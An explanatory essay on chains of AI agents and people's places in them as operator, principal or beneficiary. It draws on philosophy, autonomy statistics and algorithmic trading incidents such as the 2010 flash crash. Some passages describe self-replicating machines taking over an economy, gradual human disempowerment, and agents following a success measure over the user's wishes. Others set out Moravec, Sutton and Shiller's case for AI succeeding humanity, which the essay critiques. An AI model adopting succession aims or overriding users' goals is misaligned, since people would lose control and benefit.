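# When AI agents work for each other: people's place in automated chains of activity

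## The concern, and the three places a person can hold in a chain of agents

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. There is no agreed exact definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, loosely defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code and "sending messages to other agents". Those messages increasingly carry orders and payments. Some researchers worry that as agents hire, pay and report to one another, people will lose their place in the chain, first as those who run it and eventually as those it serves.

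In an ordinary case, a homeowner whose boiler is failing in October tells the assistant on her phone to find a replacement before the frost for no more than £3,000. The assistant sends the details to a heating supplier's agent, and the two agree on a model and a price. The assistant then instructs a payment agent, which checks the price against her limit and pays a deposit. A scheduling agent compares her calendar with the installers' and books an engineer, who arrives that Thursday.

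This is a chain of agents: a series of automated systems in which the output of one is the instruction, input or payment of the next. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, sketch much the same thing with holidays. Two people's assistants want the same room on the same date and bid for it through a third agent, and the assistant that gives way collects a payment that it can spend on its user's other requests. (Their term for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other is a "sandbox economy".)

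The homeowner has delegated, which means she has given another a task and some authority to decide how to do it. A thermostat also follows instructions, but setting one isn't delegation because it has no such authority. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a similar distinction, saying that dividing a job into parts becomes delegation when responsibility and authority are transferred with the parts. They also point out that either party can be a person or an AI, so an agent can delegate to another agent or to a human.

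When the assistant passes the payment on to another agent, it sub-delegates: it hands on part of a task that someone delegated to it. Ideally, it also passes on only part of its authority. The payment agent needs permission to spend the deposit, but not to change the boiler model. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which borrows its idea of delegation from contract law, describes several ways to set such limits. A grant of authority can apply only under a certain condition, such as within one region, or extend at most a fixed number of links, K. If K is 2, the homeowner's authority can pass through the assistant to the payment agent, but no further. The supplier's agent is also part of the chain, but the homeowner delegated nothing to it. It takes its instructions from a company that would like to sell her a more expensive boiler.

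The settings determine how much of this she sees. She is in the loop if she approves each step, including the quote, the deposit and the date. She is on the loop if the agents go ahead without asking while she watches and can intervene, for example by cancelling from a running list of messages. She is out of the loop if she does neither and learns the outcome only when the doorbell rings.

People move between these positions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. This looks like a move from in the loop to on the loop, though some of the change may only be people turning off a default setting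 that asks for approval every time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a finer scale, with five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user can be a human or another AI, so an agent in a chain can be the approver. A log full of approvals is therefore not proof that any person was in the loop.

### Operator, principal, beneficiary

Being in or out of the loop describes only what a person does while the process runs. More broadly, a person can be an operator, a principal or a beneficiary. The operator carries out or approves the steps of a process while it runs. The principal sets the goal of the process and has the standing to change or stop it. The beneficiary is whoever the process is ultimately for, and a chain has a human endpoint when its last beneficiary is a person.

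Someone who buys a boiler by ringing round the shops holds all three places at once. The homeowner with the assistant has given up most of the operating, but she remains the principal, even while she sleeps through the negotiations, because she set the goal and can call the purchase off. The assistant gives orders to the payment agent, but on her authority. She also still benefits from the purchase, because the boiler heats her home.

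A sedated patient on an automatic ventilator has given up far more control. The machine takes measurements and adjusts the next breath. Doctors are the principals, because they choose the targets and can change them. The patient can't operate or redirect the machine, but it is running entirely for the patient's sake, so it would be odd to say that it had pushed the patient aside.

Suppose an agent managing stock for a drinks company hires a worker to photograph a shelf in a shop. The agent cannot continue until the picture arrives, so the worker is in the loop as the operator of that step. But the picture is for someone else, and the worker may never learn who. RentAHuman, a marketplace with more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire, already runs a business close to this. It advertises that agents can now hire people, and lists inspecting a storefront among its examples. Whoever posts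 the task sets the proof required, an agent may choose the worker, and the money leaves escrow once the poster approves the proof.

The worker earns a fee, of course, and in a plain sense benefits. So do the boiler engineer and the payment company. "Beneficiary" has to mean something narrower than "anyone who gains", or everybody who touches a chain will qualify. A rough test is to ask whose need, if it vanished, would leave the chain with nothing to do. If the engineer falls ill, another one comes. If the homeowner sells the house, there is no boiler to install. (Rough, because the supplier's side of the chain also runs for the supplier's owners, who want the sale whoever lives in the house.)

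It can be hard to tell from outside who holds which place. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 task listings from a single day in May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Only 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and 676 carried the label "human", contrary to what the site's publicity would suggest. The sample wasn't random, and the labels come from users or from the platform. YeckehZaare warns that they cannot establish who supervised a task or who benefited from it. A bot's account may be acting for a person or a company, and usually is. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the site, describes the typical agent there as working for a firm or developer who connected it. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a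 convention that detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The courier was an operator, the organisers were presumably the principals, and the guests benefited from the delivery.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

The concern about chains of agents combines two separate claims. The displacement claim is that agents, by dealing with each other, push people out as operators and as principals. The beneficiary claim is that the chains then no longer run for people's benefit. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes displacement when it refers to agents that transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight", but that description leaves open who ends up with the goods.

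People can be displaced as operators long before they are displaced as principals. Speed is enough to remove operators, because software that makes thousands of decisions in an instant leaves no time for people to approve them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue that guardrails have to be set in advance. The homeowner's £3,000 limit is one such guardrail, and she doesn't lose control by going to bed after setting it. She would lose control if it was too late for cancelling to make a difference, or if the last agent in the chain received a different goal from the one she had set.

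*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how that last possibility can happen: the first agent summarises the request, the next receives only a partial description, and the tool at the end gets a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Suppose the homeowner had asked for a quiet boiler because it hangs on a bedroom wall. The word "quiet" could be lost at any hand-over, and every agent after that point would still do its job correctly. In the delegation paper, Tomašev and colleagues describe the underlying weakness with a term from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. In a long chain, a wide zone turns each agent into "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor".

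Agents already do a good deal with little supervision, though how much depends on the measure. Anthropic estimated in February 2026, from about a million single actions by agents, that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, a looser standard than approving every step. The share was 87% for actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. (Claude did the classifying, and people may check the results somewhere that Anthropic cannot observe.) Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports more recent figures from inside OpenAI, where agents finish without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Among successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, more than half had needed at least one human intervention, according to a September finding by OpenAI that 吕 (2026) relays in *OpenAI同日发布两份文件*, published by the Chinese business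 outlet Yicai. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that offices are messier than benchmarks. He compares task lengths at an 80% success rate and finds that those people extrapolate from a benchmark by the evaluation group METR are 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google did. The workplace figures are probably the better guide to who supervises whom.

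All of these numbers concern operators. The evidence about principals is mostly testimony. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's September account of how its researchers use agents, says that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If so, OpenAI has handed over much of the operating and kept the role of principal, but the company is not an independent source on how well it controls its own systems.

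None of this bears on who benefits, and no amount of evidence for displacement would establish the beneficiary claim. The ventilator patient has no control at all and still benefits fully. Losing the principal's place does matter, because someone who cannot redirect a chain has to hope that it goes on serving them. But a chain that could stop serving people will not do so unless something causes it to.

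A thought experiment from 1986, which JURIST recounts, helps show what is missing. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and finally buys back all its own stock, so that it has no owner. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. By the end, no person works for the company, directs it or draws a dividend from it. Despite this displacement, its customers still benefit. If the company makes boilers, for example, they can still use them to heat their homes.

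An argument for the beneficiary claim therefore has to explain how people would stop being the customers. Machines could replace them as the recipients of what machines make. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, summarise a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which a machine can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines proliferate faster than others, and when the market cannot reliably tell these from the well-behaved ones, they take over and human consumption falls to zero. Another possibility is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Here displacement does lead towards the loss of benefit, but only if institutions have served people largely because they needed people. Someone who thinks that ownership, law or ordinary human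 demand would keep institutions serving people can accept the whole displacement claim and still reject the beneficiary claim.

Conversely, a chain that ultimately served no human purpose might still employ thousands of people to photograph shelves, all of them in the loop. The number of people in the loop is therefore not evidence for or against the beneficiary claim.

The cases that bear on these claims range from observed events to formal models, and the two support different kinds of conclusions. A record of what trading programs or laboratory agents did on a certain day proves that such a thing can happen with that software and under those rules. It is weak evidence of how often it happens, and weaker evidence of where a trend will end. A model like Ely and Szentes's can establish exactly which assumptions lead to an end state that nobody has observed, in this case zero human consumption.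 Whether any actual economy meets those assumptions is a separate, empirical question.

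## What it means for a technical process to end in a human purpose

When we ask whose need keeps a chain going, we assume that purposes form a series that ends with a person. Aristotle, Adam Smith and Martin Heidegger each defended a version of this assumption, but they disagreed about what would be wrong with a series that didn't end that way.

### Where a series of purposes stops

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle observes that bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves military strategy. The purpose of the higher craft matters more, because people practise the lower one for its sake. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would go on to infinity and their desire would be "empty and vain". So unless desire is empty, people must want at least one thing for itself. His candidate is happiness, in the sense of living well, because nobody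 chooses it for the sake of anything else. Wealth doesn't qualify, since it is only useful for getting other things.

This shows only that each series of purposes ends somewhere, and different series could end at different points. (Aristotle allows for several final ends and looks for the most final of them.) For chains of agents, the weaker result is enough. The homeowner's assistant instructs a payment agent to pay a deposit to secure a boiler, and the homeowner wants the boiler in order to have a warm house in November. The series of purposes ends at about that point.

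The argument is also about whether a desire has any point, not whether an endless series can run. Someone who wanted each thing only for the sake of the next would be wasting her life, but she could stay busy for years, and software could presumably do so for longer.

Smith made a similar claim about whole economies in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). In the passage that Liberty Fund presents as *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*, he says that producers' interests deserve attention only as far as serving consumers requires it. He thought this too obvious to need proof, but he was attacking mercantilism, the trade policy of his day, which he said sacrificed consumers to producers almost constantly. His maxim is therefore about what production is for, and he knew that real economies could depart from it. He didn't specify that the consumer must be human because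 he had no reason to.

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger makes the human purpose part of what a tool is. A hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening things, fastening is for protection against bad weather, and that protection is for sheltering Dasein. Dasein is his word for the kind of being that each person is, one whose own existence is an issue for it. The series stops there because Dasein isn't for something else in the way that a hammer is. The earlier steps also depend on this last one. Dasein starts from what it lives for and goes from there to the things it uses, so a piece of steel on a stick is a hammer because shelter matters in somebody's life.

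For Aristotle, a series without an end is pointless, and for Smith, an economy is badly run when people forget its end. For Heidegger, equipment whose use led back to nobody would hardly count as equipment. But a building full of servers that served nobody would still draw power, whether or not we called it equipment. Heidegger's claim is the strongest of the three and probably the least useful here, because it could settle by definition something that ought to be investigated.

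### How technology might lose its end

Several twentieth-century critics argued that technology was already becoming detached from human purposes. The obvious reply is that every factory has owners who want the profit and customers who want the goods, so the series still ends in people. This reply works better against some critics than others.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul believed that technology grows by feeding on the problems it creates, which he called self-augmentation. Better packaging produces more refuse, and the refuse calls for incinerators and an administration to organise them. Farmers who have used pesticides can't go back, because the insects have adapted. High-yield rice needs chemical fertiliser. From cases like these, Ellul, in *The Technological System* (1977), argues roughly as follows:

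1. Technical work creates problems.
2. Only further technical work can solve them.
3. The solutions create problems of their own.
4. Technology therefore sets its own needs and meets them, and it keeps growing without a purpose from outside.

Engineers take part at every step, but Ellul thinks their role determines what they do so completely that they are "simple mouthpieces". He thinks national power and economic growth, which people may call the goal, are inevitable results of technology, whatever anyone intended.

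Ellul answers the point about owners by saying that the profit motive is alien to technology and forces an unsuitable aim on it, for example when a drug company adds a useless and expensive ingredient to an old medicine rather than looking for a new one. This seems to help his opponents, because if a financier can bend research towards money, an owner's purpose is steering it, however badly. His refuse example also involves a human purpose, since he says that the work is needed "if we do not want to perish". His cases do show people spending more and more of their effort on problems left by earlier technology. This is a loss of choice, but people can still benefit a good deal from the technology. *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* (Lovasz, 2023) defends Ellul's position and describes technology as a self-referential system that is autonomous from human beings.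 A system could be autonomous in that sense and still benefit people, for example by heating their houses.

In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, the German philosopher Günther Anders dates the real industrial revolution from the moment when machines began to make machines. In his account, most products now serve to make other products, until a machine "spits out" something for a person to use up, such as bread or a hand grenade. People appear only at the start of the process, as inventors or artisans, and at the end, as users.

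Smith could have agreed with this much, but Anders adds that by using up the product, people create the need to produce more of it, which makes their consumption one more means of production. Appetite doesn't grow by itself to match output, so another industry, advertising, has to manufacture it. Anders puts this as a proverb from Molussia, a country he invented: an honest prayer would ask for our daily hunger instead of our daily bread, so that the baking could continue.

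There is a gap in this argument. Eating supper does keep the baker in business, but it doesn't follow that people eat for the baker's sake. The conclusion needs the further premise that they wouldn't have been hungry unless somebody had made them so, and this is a lot more plausible for some goods than for bread. (Anders says that it holds for 99 percent of products, without explaining how he arrived at the figure.)

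He also claims that industry now treats whatever it can make as something it must make, and so produces thousands of things that answer no human need, not even an artificial one. His main example is the stock of weapons that could destroy humanity many times over. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* (Fuchs, 2017) lists this mismatch between production and needs as one part of what Anders called the Promethean gap, people's failure to keep pace with their own products. But in a footnote Anders blames the weapons on the arms lobby, which wanted profits and passed off its own interest as a national necessity, so even these weapons served some people's purposes.

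The American political theorist Langdon Winner is more careful than either of them, partly because he says what he isn't claiming. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he says nobody thinks that technology has parted from human motives altogether, or that the car "literally drives itself". His subject is "reverse adaptation", the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. He begins with the size of modern technical systems, which depend on a great many parts and on each other. Their managers plan and try to control more and more of what a system depends on, because anything outside their control could disrupt it. That includes customers' wishes and voters' decisions. Past some point, managing those wishes becomes easier than following them, and the purpose the system was built for becomes an obstacle to running it.

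Winner gives examples of how this happens. He takes some from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described companies buying up their suppliers, dictating prices to smaller firms or fixing sales years ahead by contract. Companies also lobby the governments that are supposed to regulate them. It can also happen without anybody planning it. American college-entrance tests, marked by computer, could measure only what a pupil could show by filling in squares with a pencil, and many pupils spent much of their final year practising for them. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools wouldn't value writing if the tests didn't require it.

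Winner also distinguishes using a technology from what he calls utilization. Using it in the full sense means taking part in the whole process, from setting the goal to enjoying the result. Most people come in only at the end, to enjoy the product. In the terms of operator, principal and beneficiary, they are only beneficiaries, and Winner thought this was already the normal relation between people and the systems that supply them.

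He can therefore accept everything in the reply about owners and users. There are people throughout the system, and they want things from it. The reply does defeat the claim that nobody wants what existing technology produces. It doesn't show that those people's wishes direct the system, or that they would have had the same wishes without it. (It also leans on profit, which is a form of wealth and so, for Aristotle, can't be where a series stops. This is usually a small difficulty, because owners spend their profits on something or a pension fund pays them out. It would be a larger one for Dan-Cohen's company that owns itself.)

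### Three ways for a purpose to drop out

The claim that technology no longer serves human purposes can therefore mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence. It can mean that no person wants the result, that the agents aren't guided by what people want, or that people want the result only because the system has shaped their wants.

A process can produce results that nobody wants. Suppose a supplier's program sends a nightly stock report to a buyer's program, which files it and returns a receipt, which the supplier's program files in turn, even though the buyer gave up the business two years ago. "Want" has to be understood broadly, or too many results will count as unwanted. A sedated patient on a ventilator isn't wanting anything at the time, and few people have ever formed a wish about sewage pumps, but they would soon object if the machines stopped. Good evidence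 of whether anyone wants a result would come from following the output to its last recipient and then, if it is safe, switching the process off to see who misses it. This may take time, since nobody misses a flood barrier until there is a storm. Payment for the process proves little, because it may be automatic too.

The extreme case of a process that does not end in a human purpose would be an economy in which machines bought everything that machines made. Claude's gift to itself, in an experiment with bargaining agents, may be a very small example, though that depends on whether some person enjoyed the result.

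People may like what agents produce even when their wants don't guide those agents, just as they sit in the shade of a tree that didn't grow to shade them. Agents can also be guided by what people want without caring about them. Smith says that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest and not to his kindness, yet the baker still bakes what people will buy, so their wants guide him. Likewise, the payment agent needn't have any feelings about the homeowner as long as its behaviour changes when her instructions do.

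One can test whether agents serve a human purpose by changing what people want and watching what the agents do. If the homeowner lowers her limit to £2,000 and the assistant goes on negotiating at £2,900, something other than her wishes is directing it. A better test would make her wishes conflict with the agents' measure of success, so that they could not satisfy both. Without that conflict, a good outcome is weak evidence, since meeting the measure will often satisfy her wishes too. An agent's assurance that it is acting for the user is even weaker evidence. Winner's school tests were a natural experiment of roughly this kind, and in that case the measure took priority over what people wanted.

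Evidence that people's wants have been shaped is the hardest to get. In "The Matrix", a chapter from the first volume of his book (1956), Anders sums up the modern commandment as "Learn to need what is offered for sale". He illustrates it with an incident from 1941, when he was walking along a highway near Los Angeles and a policeman pulled over to ask what was the matter with his car. Anders said he had never owned one because he had never needed one, and that he needed books more. The policeman got out his citation pad, apparently taking him for a vagrant. Then a friend of Anders drew up in a large sedan, Anders got in, and the policeman told him not to do it again.

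It isn't clear from this story that anybody's wants had been tampered with. In a town built for drivers, a person has an excellent reason to want a car even without ever having seen an advertisement. Winner describes this as the desire to move about becoming the desire to possess an automobile. A researcher could test for the influence of advertising by comparing people in the same town who had and hadn't seen it, or by checking whether demand faded after it stopped, but to detect the influence of the roads she would have to compare towns.

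A more general objection comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1961 reply to Galbraith, who had argued that producers create the wants they satisfy. Hayek pointed out that hardly anyone would want literature or music if other people hadn't produced it first, yet nobody concludes that these wants are unimportant. If every acquired want is suspect, only the wants for food, warmth and sex are acceptable. This third sense therefore depends heavily on the word "only". One possible test is whether people would keep a want once they knew how they had acquired it and had a real alternative. A music student probably would, but somebody who opens an app forty times a day because it buzzes might not. The test is imperfect because people judge their wants by other wants, which were also acquired.

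These three losses affect people's places in a chain differently. When no person wants the result, the chain has no human beneficiary. When people's wants don't guide the agents, people are no longer the principals, but they may still benefit, at least for a time. When people's wants have been shaped, the chain still has a human endpoint by definition, because a person receives the result and wants it, so sales figures and satisfaction surveys would look healthy.

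### Whether the loss would be bad

The two programs that exchange stock reports waste a little electricity, and it would be odd to call that a moral problem. Results that nobody wants are bad mainly because they use up resources, so the same exchange would be a disaster if it took the power, land and labour that people needed to live on. Agents that ignore what people want are a risk more than a harm in themselves, because people then depend on luck to get what they want. Neither the waste nor the risk explains why Anders calls it "truly disgraceful" that people's role should be to keep production going by consuming.

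Immanuel Kant gives a reason for it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), his formula of humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" is important because people routinely use each other as means. Someone who hires an engineer to fit a boiler uses him as a means, which is fine if he agreed to the job and she deals with him honestly. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't share the borrower's purpose, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

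On this view, it is clearly wrong to create a want in someone so that a production line can keep running, if this relies on the person not noticing. The worker who photographs a shelf for an unknown client is a harder case. He can't share a purpose nobody has told him, but he has his own purpose, earning the fee, and people in plenty of respectable jobs know just as little about what their work is for. It is also hard to say who would be breaking Kant's rule in a long chain of agents. The rule applies to beings who can act on reasons. If today's agents aren't such beings, the duty falls on the people who set up the chain or leave it running.

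The Catholic Church holds a similar principle on different grounds. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter on doctrine, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. The new encyclical draws on the Catholic teaching that the person is the end which economies and institutions exist to serve, and that nobody may reduce a person to a means. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council based human dignity on humanity's creation in the image of God.

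Unlike the Church, Kant grounds the status of an end in itself in rational nature, and the difference matters when the possible beneficiary is a machine. He held that the moral law would bind any rational being, human or not. An AI system that could truly set itself ends and act on reasons would therefore have a claim to be an end in itself on his principles. A system that only resembled people would have no such claim under the Church's. Heidegger, too, defines Dasein by its concern with its own existence and not by its biology, although he surely had only people in mind.

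Some philosophers start instead from the capacity to feel. On this view, a proper beneficiary is someone whose life can go well or badly, so if an AI system could have such a life, a chain that ended in that system would serve somebody. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, considers "super-beneficiaries", minds that would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A simple rule of doing the most good would give such minds nearly all the resources.

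One reply is that nobody knows how to tell whether a system has experiences. A language model's descriptions of its feelings are poor evidence, because it learned from human writing about feelings. Another is that a new beneficiary doesn't replace the existing ones. If the payment agent turned out to have interests, the homeowner would still need heating. Shulman and Bostrom themselves look for arrangements under which both kinds of mind could do well, which doesn't support a world without people.

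The case for succession goes further. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would in time inherit the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for such a handover instead of resisting it. The philosopher Derek Shiller states the argument most clearly in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people have strong reason to provide a much better world for future generations if the sacrifice is fairly small. Because artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans, he concludes that people have strong reason to let such creatures take their place.

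Bostrom had described how this could go wrong in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagines a society full of economic and technological marvels but with no conscious beings, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". Until somebody can rule that out, the handover risks leaving nobody to benefit. A Kantian would object even if the successors were certain to be happy, because replacing people with others whose lives contain more good treats them like products to be exchanged for better ones. This objection is strong against any plan that pushes living people aside. It is weaker against Shiller's plan, in which the present generation could live out their lives but have no human successors, although someone would still have to decide that for everyone who wanted grandchildren. Bernard Williams, in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), denied that people need a neutral justification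 for taking humanity's side. That will satisfy people who already share this loyalty, but probably nobody else.

The succession argument also depends on what the successors are like. Moravec and Shiller have in mind creatures that people would have made with care, or at least would have reason to admire. The machines that take over in Ely and Szentes's model are only the fastest copiers, and copying quickly does not make a machine's existence good for the machine or for anyone else.

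## Trading programs that deal with each other, and the contracts they make

Programs traded with each other long before anyone built an agent on a language model. Most follow fixed rules and choose very little, so they are agents only in a loose sense. They have still arrived at prices that neither side wanted and made contracts that nobody read.

### A $23 million book about flies

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, published in 1992 and by then out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper of which was priced at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 for shipping.

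Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out how the two sellers' programs set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The first rule makes sense for a seller that has the book and wants to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have a copy. Some customers might pay extra for its long record of good ratings, and if one did, bordeebook would have to buy profnath's copy and would keep the difference.

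Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. Suppose bordeebook starts at $100. Profnath sets its price at $99.83, and bordeebook then raises its own to $126.84. After ten rounds bordeebook's price is about $1,078, after thirty it is about $125,000, and after 52 it is $23.4 million. Any two multipliers whose product is above 1 will eventually push the price this high, while a product below 1 would shrink it towards zero.

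The prices Eisen recorded fit the rules closely. Eight rounds from the $3,536,675.57 he saw on his second day lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93, give or take about $50 for rounding. At one round a day, a climb from about $100 to that peak would have taken more than seven weeks, so it had probably been going on for over a month before anyone in the laboratory saw it.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and Eisen concludes that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's program multiplied as usual and arrived at $134.97, so one person's correction repaired both prices. (Unless profnath also changed its rule, the climb would have started again.)

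No one was operating either program day to day, but both sellers were still principals because they had chosen the rules and could change them in minutes. They weren't checking the price, which is understandable in a business with thousands of titles. For those weeks, the price no longer reflected what either seller wanted, since asking $23 million for the book made it unsellable. Nobody benefited, and the harm was at most a lost sale.

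### The crash of 6 May 2010

The booksellers had weeks to notice their mistake, but people in the US stock market on 6 May 2010 had minutes, and at the worst point about fifteen seconds. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent months reconstructing what happened that afternoon, and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their findings.

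The main indices were already down more than 4% amid bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts as a hedge for shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The order was worth over $4 billion, according to CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) in *Crash Cart*.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed each minute to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so this rule helps avoid swamping the market. But it fails if volume is high because the same contracts keep changing hands. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of manual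 orders and programs that took account of price and time.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon sold to reduce their holdings, and between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3%. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff's name for this, a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7% in those seconds, and the high volume signalled the fund's program to sell faster.

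At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. Prices steadied and soon began to recover.

People still disagree about how much of this the fast traders caused. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that the official account hadn't convinced everyone in the business, and suggested that the hot-potato explanation might be misleading. The exchange defended the fund, pointing out that its order was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was running. The second figure is a weak defence, because the program was designed to sell 9% of whatever volume there was, including volume from the same contracts going back and forth.

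The best later evidence comes from *The Flash Crash* (2017), in which Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined transaction records and found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The firms therefore did not panic or suddenly turn against the market, but their programs kept trading as usual in abnormal conditions, much as bordeebook's did. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. His plea does not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash, and Chilton's conclusion that there was "no one culprit" still seems right.

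The dispute about causes has little bearing on who was in control. The people at the fund could have stopped their program at any time in those 20 minutes, so they were still principals. Nobody at a high-frequency firm could have reviewed 27,000 contracts in fifteen seconds, though somebody had decided beforehand what the firm's program would do. The trading was also meant to benefit people. The fund was protecting its investors, and the fast traders' owners wanted a profit. Even in the hot potato trading, each firm was trying to get rid of a risk, and the contracts went in a circle because all the firms were doing this at once.

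### What a trading pause does

Five seconds is too short for a person to understand a falling market. The exchange's pause was automatic, and it worked mainly by giving new buy orders time to arrive. People had decided earlier that trading should stop under certain conditions. That rule was the same general kind of safeguard as the homeowner's £3,000 limit, but it covered everyone in that market.

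Many trading firms had their own pauses, which did put people back in the loop. When prices moved too far, a firm's program stopped until its staff had looked at the market. This was prudent for each firm but bad for the market as a whole, because the firms that stopped were the ones that normally stood ready to buy. Other programs kept selling to whoever was left. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

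That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades at prices more than 60% away from where they had been before the plunge, which covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. They had to set a cutoff somewhere, but it meant that if an investor's automatic order had sold her shares at half price, the sale stood.

The crash had not triggered the market-wide halts introduced after the 1987 crash, because the indices did not fall far enough. Within weeks, the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual large-company shares that moved 10% in five minutes. It later replaced these with price bands outside which shares could not trade. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the new system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities. Many of these were funds that hold other shares, and such a fund is hard to value when trading in the shares it holds has also stopped. A pause that restores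 control in one place can therefore remove information that people need elsewhere.

### Quoine v B2C2

The American exchanges' rules let them cancel absurd trades. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered what happens when there is no such rule and a purchase goes through at a placeholder price.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was by far its largest market-maker, meaning it kept offers on display so that other users had somebody to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and failed to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers to trade bitcoin and ether. No warning appeared, because the warnings were switched off. Over the next six days the old offers gradually ran out.

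B2C2, a trading firm, had a program on the exchange that based its prices on the twenty best offers it could find. Maxime Boonen, a director of the firm, had written nearly all of it. He realised that the program would fail if there were no offers to read, so he made it fall back to selling ether at 10 bitcoin each, compared with a market price of about 0.04. He had started with "a very high number", then tried 50, before settling on 10.

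On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated from the nearly empty list of offers that two customers, who had borrowed ether to trade with, no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether to repay their loans at the best price available, which was now Boonen's fallback. In thirteen trades, the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the normal price of about 12 bitcoin. One customer, a firm called Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software spent some 3,000 on its behalf because nobody had designed it to check customers' balances.

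At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. The user agreement described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine hadn't done enough to make the notice part of the agreement.

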